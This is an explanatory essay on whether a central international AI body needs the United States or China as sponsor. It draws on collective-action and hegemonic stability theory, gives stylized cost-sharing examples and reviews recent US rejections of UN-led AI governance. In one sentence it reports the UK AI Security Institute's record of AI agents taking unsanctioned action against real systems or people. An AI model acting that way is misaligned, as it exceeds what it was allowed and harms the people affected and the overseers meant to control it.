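# Whether a central international AI body needs a great power as sponsor

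## What it means for a central AI body to need a sponsor

The global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, principles, standards and forums through which governments try to manage a technology that crosses borders. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars who mapped the field in 2025 coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy and little division of labor among them. Political scientists use the term regime complex for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none in charge. Participation is also uneven. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich economies, belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others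 belonged to none.

Many proposals would centralize AI governance by moving functions such as assessment, standard-setting or inspection from many forums into a central body. Such a body is a single international organization with its own secretariat and a recognized lead role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, 2025).

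A central AI body needs a sponsor, meaning a state or a few states acting together that propose the body, bear much of its cost, recruit members and accept its rules. The dispute is over whether the sponsor must be a great power, a state whose market and capabilities let it shape or block rules for others. In AI, the great powers are the United States and China, which are also the two frontier AI states, where companies develop the most capable models.

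### One body or many

The debate over centralization goes back to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a January 2020 conference paper by Cihon, Maas and Kemp, who treated centralization as a matter of degree. Trade is near the centralized end, with most of its rules under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is much nearer the other end, with hundreds of separate and sometimes overlapping agreements. They called the condition at that other end fragmentation, meaning a patchwork of organizations that cover the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules.

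Their first argument for a central body is that it would have more power. The WTO, for example, carries so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered institutions can also work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacing ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to agree on an amendment. Having many forums also costs more, because poorer states and civil society groups have to send people to all of them and every secretariat has to find its own machine-learning experts.

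However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs; the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, much else fails too. It faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep states out and wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Cihon and colleagues thought the result would depend on design, so they did not pick a side. They also thought that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

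They observe that fragmentation lets states shop for the forum that suits them, and that powerful states, above all the United States, do this most successfully. A great power therefore loses some of this advantage when functions move into a central body, so the governments best able to build one may have the least reason to want it.

Newer work has mostly defended the many-bodies view. Kerry and colleagues call consolidation premature and compare good AI governance to the internet, where duplication makes the system resilient and lets different approaches compete. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports more qualified views from an April 2026 meeting of officials and experts. Participants did not regard the number of instruments as a problem in itself, but some complained that diverging terms and definitions force organizations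 to spend their energy reconciling rules, and that small organizations and public agencies suffer most. They also feared that harmonization would settle on the lowest common denominator.

Chesterman argues that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power would create it. His essay reviews a 600-page book on AI governance published in 2025 by Matthijs Maas, one of the three authors of the 2020 paper. Chesterman found the word "we" more than 400 times in the book and no mention of an architect. When UN members discussed the matter at a summit in 2024, they did not want an ambitious structure and had no money for one. The 2020 paper had already conceded part of Chesterman's point. It noted that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are centralized and powerful, but that they had the express support of the United States and may simply have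 put state power into institutional form.

### What a sponsor does

Proposing, paying, recruiting and accepting rules are separate acts, and one state may perform some of them without the others.

Proposing a body is the least demanding part of sponsoring one. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies. Canada and France, both middle-sized states, could put the panel on the agenda but could not get it through a forum where a great power held a veto.

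An international AI body can start recruiting members well before it settles who will fund it. China's proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which was established in Shanghai in July 2026, opened membership to any sovereign state without a test of political values. Guey and colleagues noted that, as late as that June, it was still undefined who would pay and who would make decisions.

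Accepting the rules is the hardest part of sponsorship, and a state can play a large role in founding a regime while mostly avoiding it. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most legal obligations so that an American president could join without a Senate vote. The United States therefore shaped the text for every country, but it stayed in the agreement only for a time.

A state that binds itself on AI must also bind its companies, because private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman points to the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with human rights law but only "called on" technology companies to respect the same rights. Domestic controls also do not always outlast the government that made them. In January 2025, the Biden administration imposed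 export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of certain advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

A great power may also do none of these four things and stand aside. The 2019 veto is good evidence that American opposition can stop a proposal in a given forum, but weaker evidence that a body needs American sponsorship, because American tolerance might have been enough.

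### Founding a body and making it effective

Writers who call a great-power sponsor a precondition often don't say what it is a precondition for. They could mean either of two claims. The founding claim is that no central AI body will come into existence unless a great power sponsors it. The effectiveness claim is that such a body might exist without one, but it would not change what frontier developers do.

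The two claims need different evidence. One working organization of the right kind with no great power behind it would be enough to refute the founding claim. As a rough test of whether an organization exists in more than name, Guey and colleagues give one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, scores four out of five. The UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI score three, and WAICO, as proposed, scored one. The effectiveness claim depends on whether a developer has ever altered a model because of the institution. The scale doesn't measure this, so a high score cannot refute that claim.

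Either claim can hold without the other. A great power may be necessary at the start and dispensable later. ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages internet domain names, began with a board that a US agency appointed. The US government later ended that link, and the board now answers to the internet's users and operators. The reverse can also happen. States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention since 2014, so a forum exists. But Chesterman observes that states more capable of deploying the weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments there.

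### A ladder of functions

How much a central AI body needs the frontier AI states depends on its function. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) summarizes two ways of classifying such bodies. A 2023 review by Maas and José Jaime Villalobos grouped 47 proposals under seven functions, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and sharing benefits. The same year, Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed four bodies, one each for scientific positions, norms and standards, access to advanced AI, and safety. The table below lists similar functions by how much they depend on the United States and China, starting with the least dependent.

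| Function | What the body does | What it needs from the frontier AI states |
|---|---|---|
| Forum and training | Hosts talks; trains officials and engineers | Nothing that other members cannot supply |
| Scientific assessment | Reports on capabilities and risks | Published research, and ideally developers' own data |
| Standards | Writes common methods for testing and documentation | Adoption by developers, which access to markets may encourage |
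| Incident reporting | Collects and shares accounts of failures | Reports from the firms that see the failures first |
| Inspection | Examines models, data centers and safeguards | Legal and physical access |
| Limits on development | Caps or forbids certain kinds of training | Consent, and enforcement on their own territory |

The order is approximate. Scientific assessment, for instance, is becoming harder for outsiders to do. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power went into a model, but an independent panel would have less information than the developers.

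Incident reporting and evaluation are harder for a central body to take on without a great power as sponsor. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, covering four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings. A coalition of these jurisdictions might agree on stronger rules than their domestic ones, but its members would start with little legal authority to pool.

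A government institute in a country without its own frontier developer can learn a good deal about a model, but it cannot order the developer to stop. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

For the most ambitious forms of AI governance, even opponents of centralization accept that the two great powers, the United States and China, are indispensable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability, with both countries as the initial members of the governing council. Kerry and colleagues, who want a network rather than a central regulator, say that no broader consensus on military AI is possible unless those two agree.

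Inspection may be a partial exception. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that where great powers cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or commitments, third countries with the technical expertise could mediate and certify. That would give other countries a substantial role high on the ladder, but only after the United States and China had admitted inspectors.

### How much of AI the two great powers hold

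The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, using customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which the group's median estimate puts at roughly a third of China's computing power.

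*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) puts the combined share of the United States and China at 90% of global computing power. That matches an older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters as of May 2025, with about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. The newer data, which cover chips more generally, put the combined share at about 82%.

Winter-Levy and Leicht say that the United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. The gap in private AI investment is much wider, with $285.9 billion invested in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, as Fortune (2026) reported from the Stanford survey.

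China looks much stronger in results than in resources. It produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and five from South Korea, which came third. By Stanford HAI's measure, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

A central AI body would therefore gain different things from American and Chinese sponsorship. Chinese sponsorship would bring the models of a close competitor to the United States under the body's rules, but only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, and the US government has the most direct authority over them.

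Some choke points are in other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and every advanced chip factory depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

### Who counts as a middle power

In AI, a middle power is a state that has significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight but is not a frontier AI state. Japan, Canada and Germany are examples, and the EU counts as one although it is not a state. Schwab and colleagues found no settled definition of the term among scholars of international relations, who have based it on material and military strength, regional influence, behavior in multilateral institutions or what governments call themselves.

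Writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways. Chatham House, a London think tank, applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence the technology. Winter-Levy and Leicht reserve it for states such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have substantial capacity and resources. Schwab and colleagues ask whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer and whether it has some control over how models are used. France and Canada are borderline on that test because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models there, but with too little computing power to count as frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues reject wealth as the test because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample.

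One can also object to sorting states by their distance from the frontier at all. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a "Global Majority" of countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania whose priorities Western states and companies have sidelined. Many of these countries would not qualify as middle powers under definitions that favor wealthier states. A coalition based on those definitions would have most of the money and technical skill available outside the two great powers, but a far smaller share of the world's governments.

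## The view that only a great power can build a central body

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether international institutions need a dominant state behind them. Those who think so hold some version of hegemonic stability theory, named for the hegemon, a state far stronger than any other. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, stated the theory as the claim that an open and stable world economy is most likely when one state dominates.

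Combining the parts of this literature gives a stricter argument about AI governance. A central body is a shared good, so states benefit from it whether or not they pay. Large groups rarely pay for shared goods unless one member gains enough to justify paying the full cost alone, and only a great power gains that much. Even if other states did pay, their rules would have little effect without the largest markets. The points about payment support the founding claim, and the point about markets supports the effectiveness claim.

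### Why large groups under-provide shared goods

The premises about payment come from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that groups do not necessarily pursue their common interests as individuals pursue their own, contrary to what social scientists had commonly assumed. A collective good is one that a group cannot withhold from any of its members, so each member gets it whether or not they pay and would rather the others paid.

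He then worked out when one member would pay anyway. Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group. A member who receives a fraction F of that value gains from paying the whole bill if F × V is greater than C, which means F must be greater than C/V. If an international body were worth four times what it costs, a state would need to receive more than a quarter of the world's benefit to gain from paying for it alone.

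Olson sorted groups by this test. In a privileged group, at least one member passes it, so the group will probably get some of the good even without any organization. In an intermediate group, nobody passes, but the members are few enough to notice whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. A latent group has so many members that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and it gets nothing unless it can reward or punish members individually. Olson called these rewards and punishments selective incentives.

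Having one large member helps, but the group still gets too little of the good. A state that receives 30% of the benefit will stop paying for more once an extra dollar brings the whole group less than $3.33, even though the group gains whenever an extra dollar brings it more than $1. The smaller members, who by then have more than they would have bought for themselves, pay little or nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it might help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of the United Nations and NATO, and why international organizations always complain that they are short of money.

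States are probably not a latent group. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, pointed out that there were only about 150 of them, that many played no significant part in a given negotiation, and that a handful of governments could watch and respond to one another. He also noted that international institutions often reserve some benefits for members. Only members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, can borrow from it. An AI body could reserve training or shared computing power in the same way, though outsiders would still benefit if it lowered the risk of a global accident. States are therefore an intermediate group, for which Olson's theory gives no definite prediction. The case for a great power is that it might turn this intermediate group into a privileged one.

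### The leader that pays for everyone

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, blamed the depth of the Great Depression on the lack of such a member. He wrote in 1973 that the world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in E-International Relations). According to a summary from the Independent Institute, the stabilizer keeps its market relatively open to goods that others are desperate to sell, provides long-term loans that offset the business cycle, and acts as lender of last resort. After 1929, Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was unwilling to.

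Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, gave the leader a more selfish motive. He argued that states want power, income, growth and social stability, and that a dominant economy can get these from open trade and has the means to get other states to take part. On this view, a leading power was necessary both to create free trade and to maintain it. He tested the theory on six periods since the early nineteenth century, and it fully explained only three. Trade stayed fairly open from 1900 to 1913 although Britain's lead was shrinking, and between the world wars the United States was strong enough to lead but did not. Krasner attributed these exceptions to states keeping old policies until a crisis forces them to change. The interwar case is more worrying for a proposed central AI body, because it means a state can have the power to sponsor an institution for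 decades and not use it.

Kindleberger and Krasner also described different kinds of leader. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separated a benevolent strand of the theory, in which the leader provides the good and others enjoy it, from a coercive strand, in which the leader can make others contribute. A benevolent sponsor of an AI body would pay most of its budget and get little thanks. A coercive sponsor could use access to chips or models to collect contributions and write rules that suit its own companies, so smaller states might reasonably prefer to have no body.

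*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) turns some of these ideas into a formal model. In each period the largest economy chooses whether trade will run on rules or on bargaining power, and it bears a cost if it sets up rules. A merely dominant leader prefers power because it can extract more from smaller countries. A hegemon needs rules because it is so much larger that smaller countries would otherwise expect exploitation and stay out. Once the world is in a power-based system, only a hegemon will switch to rules, and only if the cost is not too high.

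This is the best formal support for the founding claim, but it only partly applies to AI. The hegemon in the model pays for rules because smaller countries would otherwise refuse to deal with it. The United States does not obviously need a central body to get other countries to use American models. It is also unclear whether AI has a hegemon. The United States has far more computing power than China, but its best models are only slightly better. Carvalho and colleagues found that rules are harder to sustain with two leaders, because each may exploit its own market power or leave the other to pay for the rules.

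*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* (Bailin, 2000) proposes that a small group of great powers such as the G7 can serve as the stabilizer in place of a single state, provided that an institution shapes their behavior and holds them to their agreements. This extends the theory to joint sponsorship, but if the powers need an institution before they can act together, their joint leadership cannot fully explain how the first institution arose.

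### Agreement among the largest markets

In *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*, calling a concert of great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance" on any issue that crosses borders. He measures power by the size of the market that a government regulates. Companies that want to sell in a large market follow its rules, and other governments tend to adopt those rules.

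Whether the great powers agree depends on adjustment costs, the burden on a country of changing its existing rules. Adjustment costs are highest where industries or consumers are deeply invested in those rules and can't easily move elsewhere. The United States and the European Union, the two great powers in Drezner's account, coordinated on much of internet governance because adjustment costs were low. They did not agree on genetically modified crops, where farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had a lot at stake.

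Other states can block a decision in an organization with universal membership, but Drezner thought this made little difference because the great powers can go elsewhere. When the International Telecommunication Union threatened to complicate the running of the internet, they turned to ICANN. When developing countries won a public-health exception to patent rules at the WTO, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter terms.

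The book sorts the possible results by whether the great powers agree with each other and whether the other states agree with them. The last column of the table applies the scheme to AI.

| Outcome | Great powers | Other states | Nearest AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonized standards | Agree | Mostly agree with them | Some technical standards |
| Club standards | Agree | Many disagree | G7 and Global Partnership on AI, but only if the EU counts as a great power and China does not |
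| Rival standards | Disagree | Divide between the great powers | Pax Silica and WAICO |
| Sham standards | Disagree | Disagree with both | Parts of the Global Digital Compact; the talks on autonomous weapons come close |

Harmonized standards usually come from organizations open to all. The closest match in AI is the technical work of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose joint AI committee includes both American and Chinese members. Agreement there is relatively easy because the standards are voluntary and mostly concern terms, methods and management.

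When great powers agree with each other but face resistance from others, they write club standards in a smaller forum and then press the others to accept them. American and European officials did this for finance through the Financial Stability Forum after the crises of the 1990s. The G7's work on AI takes the same form. But China is not a G7 member, so this work has a concert of great powers behind it only if we use Drezner's 2007 list of great powers, which leaves China out.

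Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on secure supply chains for AI, and China's WAICO look like the beginnings of a rivalry in which each great power gathers states around its own institution. But the two bodies deal with different matters, and a country could in principle belong to both, so they are not yet rival standards in the strict sense.

The legal scholar Kal Raustiala describes sham standards in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) as standards that look like rules but are too loose to have any real effect. The passage of the Global Digital Compact that only calls on technology companies to respect human rights fits this description. The autonomous weapons talks have often come close to it, although states that are still arguing over rules have not necessarily produced a sham. Raustiala's classification does not apply to the UN's scientific panel, which assesses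 evidence and sets no standards.

The EU is still a great power by market size, so a coalition of the EU, Japan, Canada and others would include one of the powers Drezner considered essential, and its success would not count against his view. If great powers are instead defined by frontier AI capability, the same coalition does not include one. Some of the disagreement over whether middle powers can lead comes from this choice of measure.

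Ann Florini, who replied to Drezner from Singapore, objected that a theory built around the United States and Europe was already out of date because of Asia's rise. She also argued that governments are not the only regulators. After public campaigns over AIDS, drug companies dropped a legal case against South Africa and cut their prices, although the patent rules still favored them. This is evidence that firms can change course without a great-power agreement. But the drug companies faced a visible emergency and gave up limited revenue, while an AI developer that agreed to delay a model might lose its position to a competitor.

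Drezner built his theory for economic regulation, and it fits AI awkwardly on one point. He expected the least coordination in old industries that cannot move. AI is young, much of it is mobile, and few countries have binding rules to give up, so by his reasoning the United States and China should find agreement fairly easy. The obvious reason they have not is security rivalry, which adjustment costs do not capture well. If anything, this strengthens the pessimistic part of his argument, because the concert he thought necessary is harder to reach in AI than his theory would predict.

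### Coalitions just large enough to pay

Snidal disputed the premise about payment. He argued that hegemonic stability theory has to assume both that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively, and he expected the second assumption to fail often. Even if no state gains enough to pay for a good alone, a few states might gain enough to pay for it together. The minimum coalition, or k-group, is the smallest set of states that gains more from providing a good than it pays, even if no one else contributes.

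Suppose that a central AI body costs 100 and is worth 90 to the United States, 60 to China and 25 to each of six middle powers. Its total value is 300. Assume for now that these values do not depend on who joins.

By Olson's test, a state would pay for the body alone only if it received more than a third of the total value (100/300). The United States would receive 30%, so the group is not privileged, and a strict reading of hegemonic stability theory would predict no body. But the United States and China together would receive 150 if they paid the 100, and so would the six middle powers. Either coalition would be 50 better off than with no body.

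Both groups are larger than necessary. The United States and one middle power would together receive 115, which is enough. China would need two middle powers, for a total of 110. Without either great power, four middle powers would break even and five would come out ahead by 25. Including a great power reduces the number of governments that have to agree, but at these values neither great power is necessary.

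Suppose the body had once been worth 110 to the United States. The United States would have paid for all of it, and other states would have benefited for free. Under hegemonic stability theory, a fall from 110 to 90 would seem to end the body. By Snidal's reasoning, the other states might start sharing the cost, because they could no longer count on the United States to pay. He concluded from his models that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a whole and distribute the benefits more fairly.

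Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can outlast a hegemon, but they called Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and offered a different model. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, defended the older theory, arguing that critics had overstated their case against its premises about public goods and privileged groups.

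The example also shows why a minimum coalition may fail to form. If the six middle powers split the bill equally, each pays about 16.7 and gains 8.3. A state that drops out while the other five carry on gets the full 25 without paying. All six have this incentive, and if more than two drop out, the body is no longer worth its cost to the rest. The two great powers have a different problem, because neither can build the body without the other. Any split in which the United States pays between 40 and 90 leaves neither worse off, so each has a reason to hold out for better terms. Olson saw this kind of bargaining as a serious obstacle wherever an agreement needs everyone's consent.

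Opposition from a great power would be worse than its absence. Each of the six gains only 8.3 after paying its share, so the threat of a loss of 9, through tariffs or restricted access to chips, would outweigh the benefit of joining. The six might therefore be able to build the body without American money, but not if the United States threatened them in this way.

### How much of the value survives

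The example has so far assumed that a body without the United States and China is worth as much to its members as one that includes them. Drezner would reject this assumption, because if the two great powers' companies ignore the rules, the middle powers will have paid for something much less useful. His disagreement with Snidal therefore depends on how much of the body's value remains without the great powers, which neither theory specifies.

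The six middle powers pay 100 and receive 150 multiplied by the share of the value that survives, so they break even if that share is two-thirds. At that point all six are needed, because five would receive only 83, which is less than the cost of 100.

The surviving share depends on what the body does. The table below gives a percentage for each function, from hosting a forum to limiting development. The percentages are ordered by how much each function needs the frontier AI states, but these figures are also invented, and nobody has measured the actual shares.

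| Function | Share of value that survives | Worth to the six | Gain or loss after paying 100 | Middle powers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum and training | 90% | 135 | +35 | 5 |
| Scientific assessment | 80% | 120 | +20 | 5 |
| Standards | 70% | 105 | +5 | 6 |
| Incident reporting | 40% | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Inspection | 20% | 30 | −70 | 20 |
| Limits on development | 10% | 15 | −85 | 40 |

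If the great powers stay away, members of a forum can still meet and train their officials, but most of the important incident reports would have to come from American or Chinese companies. Inspectors could still visit data centers on members' territory, which is why inspection keeps some value in the table. Limits on development would apply to almost none of the companies they were meant for.

Standards are close to breaking even, so small changes in the assumptions determine whether the six gain or lose. At 70% they gain 5, and at 60% they lose 10. The true percentage would depend on whether developers adopt a coalition's standards to keep selling in its markets. Drezner himself describes this mechanism, and it can favor a middle-power coalition if its market is large enough.

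Costs also differ by function, although the table sets them all at 100. A forum that cost only 30 would break even if a fifth of its value survived. An inspectorate would probably cost much more than a forum, so the upper end of the ladder is probably even harder to reach than the table suggests.

Twenty middle powers that each valued the body at 25 could pay for inspection even at a surviving share of 20%. But Olson's argument about large groups applies to a coalition that needs this many members. Twenty governments are harder to organize than six, and each can more easily assume that the others will manage without it.

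Adding one great power would lower the break-even point considerably. If China joined the six and valued the body at 60 times the same surviving share, the coalition would break even at about 48% instead of 67%. If the United States joined instead of China, it would break even at about 42%. The surviving share would presumably also rise, and by more with the United States, because its companies own so much of the computing power.

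### Leadership without power

The example leaves out how states find a deal worth having. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, distinguished three kinds of leadership in negotiations over new institutions. A structural leader turns a state's material power into bargaining leverage, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. An entrepreneurial leader uses negotiating skill to frame issues, invent compromises and build support. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas through which the parties understand the problem. Young treats leaders as individuals. Some represent powerful states, but a diplomat from a small country or a scientist without government backing can also lead.

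Middle powers can supply entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership in AI. Canada and France supplied some of both when they proposed an international AI panel, but the American veto showed the limits of such leadership. Young's argument weakens the view that only a powerful sponsor can propose a body or recruit members, but it does much less to weaken the premise that rules need power behind them. A skilled negotiator could help the six states in the example divide a bill of 100, but could not get their inspectors into a laboratory in California.

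### Institutions that outlast their founder

Keohane replied that theorists of hegemony had conflated creating an institution with maintaining it. He accepted that American dominance had played a large part in creating the postwar economic institutions, but denied that they would collapse as it declined. He argued that the IMF and the trade regime of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had already outlived the period of American dominance that produced them. He returned to this theme three decades later in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (Keohane 2016).

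In his explanation, governments find it hard to make agreements because they do not know what others will do and because each new negotiation takes time and money. An institution reduces these problems once it exists. Officials get to know one another and exchange documents, and members can compare each new proposal with rules they already share. Much of the expense of building the institution is a sunk cost, which members cannot recover by leaving, so they may keep one that none of them would design the same way again.

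Repeated dealings also make cheating less attractive. Keohane illustrated this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In his version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 4. If the game is repeated and the other player responds to cheating by never cooperating again, a cheater gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation is then worthwhile as long as a player values a point in the next round at least half as much as a point now.

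AI makes this condition harder to meet. A government that expected one breakthrough to settle the competition would care little about later rounds, and it might doubt that it could detect cheating in time to respond. Keohane had economic negotiations in mind, where governments meet repeatedly on many subjects and a state that breaks one agreement can be punished for it in another. The United States and China have such links through trade and finance, so even a government that expected a single breakthrough to be decisive would risk something by breaking an AI agreement.

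The model of Carvalho and colleagues partly supports Keohane. In it, a dominant country that inherits rules may keep them, even though it would gain in the short run by dropping them, because it fears living under another country's power later. This works only if leadership changes hands often enough and governments are patient. The model also shows that rules are easier to sustain with several smaller leaders, who share the burden of setting them up, than with two dominant ones. But this result assumes that each smaller leader still prefers having rules after contributing its share, and a coalition of middle powers would have to establish that this is true of its members.

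Keohane's argument implies that if a great power founded a central AI body, other governments might keep it going after that power lost interest. But a coalition with no great power would still have to get through the expensive founding period on its own. Keohane thought this was possible where shared interests were strong and a few governments could monitor one another. He also thought existing institutions could make it easier by building trust.

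He added that a sudden and severe crisis could push states into creating an institution without a hegemon. In the example, a serious AI accident might raise the body's value to each middle power from 25 to 40. The six would then break even if about 42% of the value survived, instead of 67%. Standards would become clearly worthwhile for them. Incident reporting, at the assumed share of 40%, would fall just short, and inspection would still fall far short.

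## The United States' refusal of centralized governance

The minimum coalition example assumed that a central AI body would be worth 90 to the United States, so American sponsorship depended only on how states divided the costs. Since 2025, however, the US government has described such a body as harmful. If that is its real view, it values the body at less than zero, and reducing its share of the costs would not persuade it to join.

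### From sponsoring a resolution to rejecting control

In March 2024 the United States was still gathering support for AI governance at the UN. American diplomats drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution encouraged governments to develop safeguards and help poorer countries gain access to the technology, but it was not binding and created no institution. Even then, the United States did only two of a sponsor's four jobs, proposing and recruiting.

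Michael Kratsios, President Trump's director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council on September 24, 2025, that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted the change of tone from earlier American statements. The United States was not alone, since CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that Council members disagreed over whether to centralize governance or leave it to national frameworks. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the US government called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national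 sovereignty.

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations, 31 of them in the UN system. None was devoted mainly to AI. Many worked on climate, energy or the environment, and two, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, worked on digital policy. The order did not cover the OECD or the International Telecommunication Union, which both work extensively on AI. The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which Trump had ordered a year earlier, took effect the same month.

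The most relevant body on the list is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which many writers take as the model for a scientific panel on AI. The administration was willing to leave the IPCC even though the panel only assesses research and does not regulate, but the administration's dispute with it was about climate policy.

Kratsios repeated the refusal in New Delhi in February 2026, in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and he criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "general atmosphere of fear". He also said the United States would help other countries buy American chips, data centers and models, with loans for those that could not afford them and volunteers to help put them to use.

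In June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, also attacked the UN, but for encouraging every country to own a minimum of computers, data and models. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) predicted "synchronized mediocrity", with forty governments paying for copies of the same technology in markets too small to support them. Helberg preferred "innovation sovereignty", the power to create what does not yet exist. His example was 5G, where American companies bought network equipment from allies and concentrated on the software that runs over it.

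Kratsios accused international bodies of centralizing control, and Helberg accused the UN of scattering production. These views are compatible, but the two officials gave other countries slightly different advice. In New Delhi, Kratsios promoted "sovereign models" and announced a National Champions Initiative to connect foreign companies with American technology. Four months later, Helberg mocked governments that pledged a sovereign model and a national champion. They agreed that other countries should build on American technology and should not look to the UN for direction.

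On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the Department of Justice to watch the technology instead. Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said that the leading countries must share information about new dangers.

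### Testing the American arguments

The administration argues first that bureaucracy slows adoption. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned out of fear. But national authorities, not the International Atomic Energy Agency, license reactors, so his example is mainly a warning about domestic regulation. In the same speech, he said that low public trust and unclear rules were holding back adoption in the United States, and that developing countries also lacked money and technical skill. He did not list international bureaucracy among the obstacles in either case. A central body could even speed adoption by training officials or agreeing on common tests that make systems easier to trust.

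His argument is stronger against a body that would license models or inspect them before release, because a regulator that moved as slowly as a round of trade talks would be useless for AI. The objection therefore applies mostly to functions at the upper end of the ladder, but the administration uses it against all of them.

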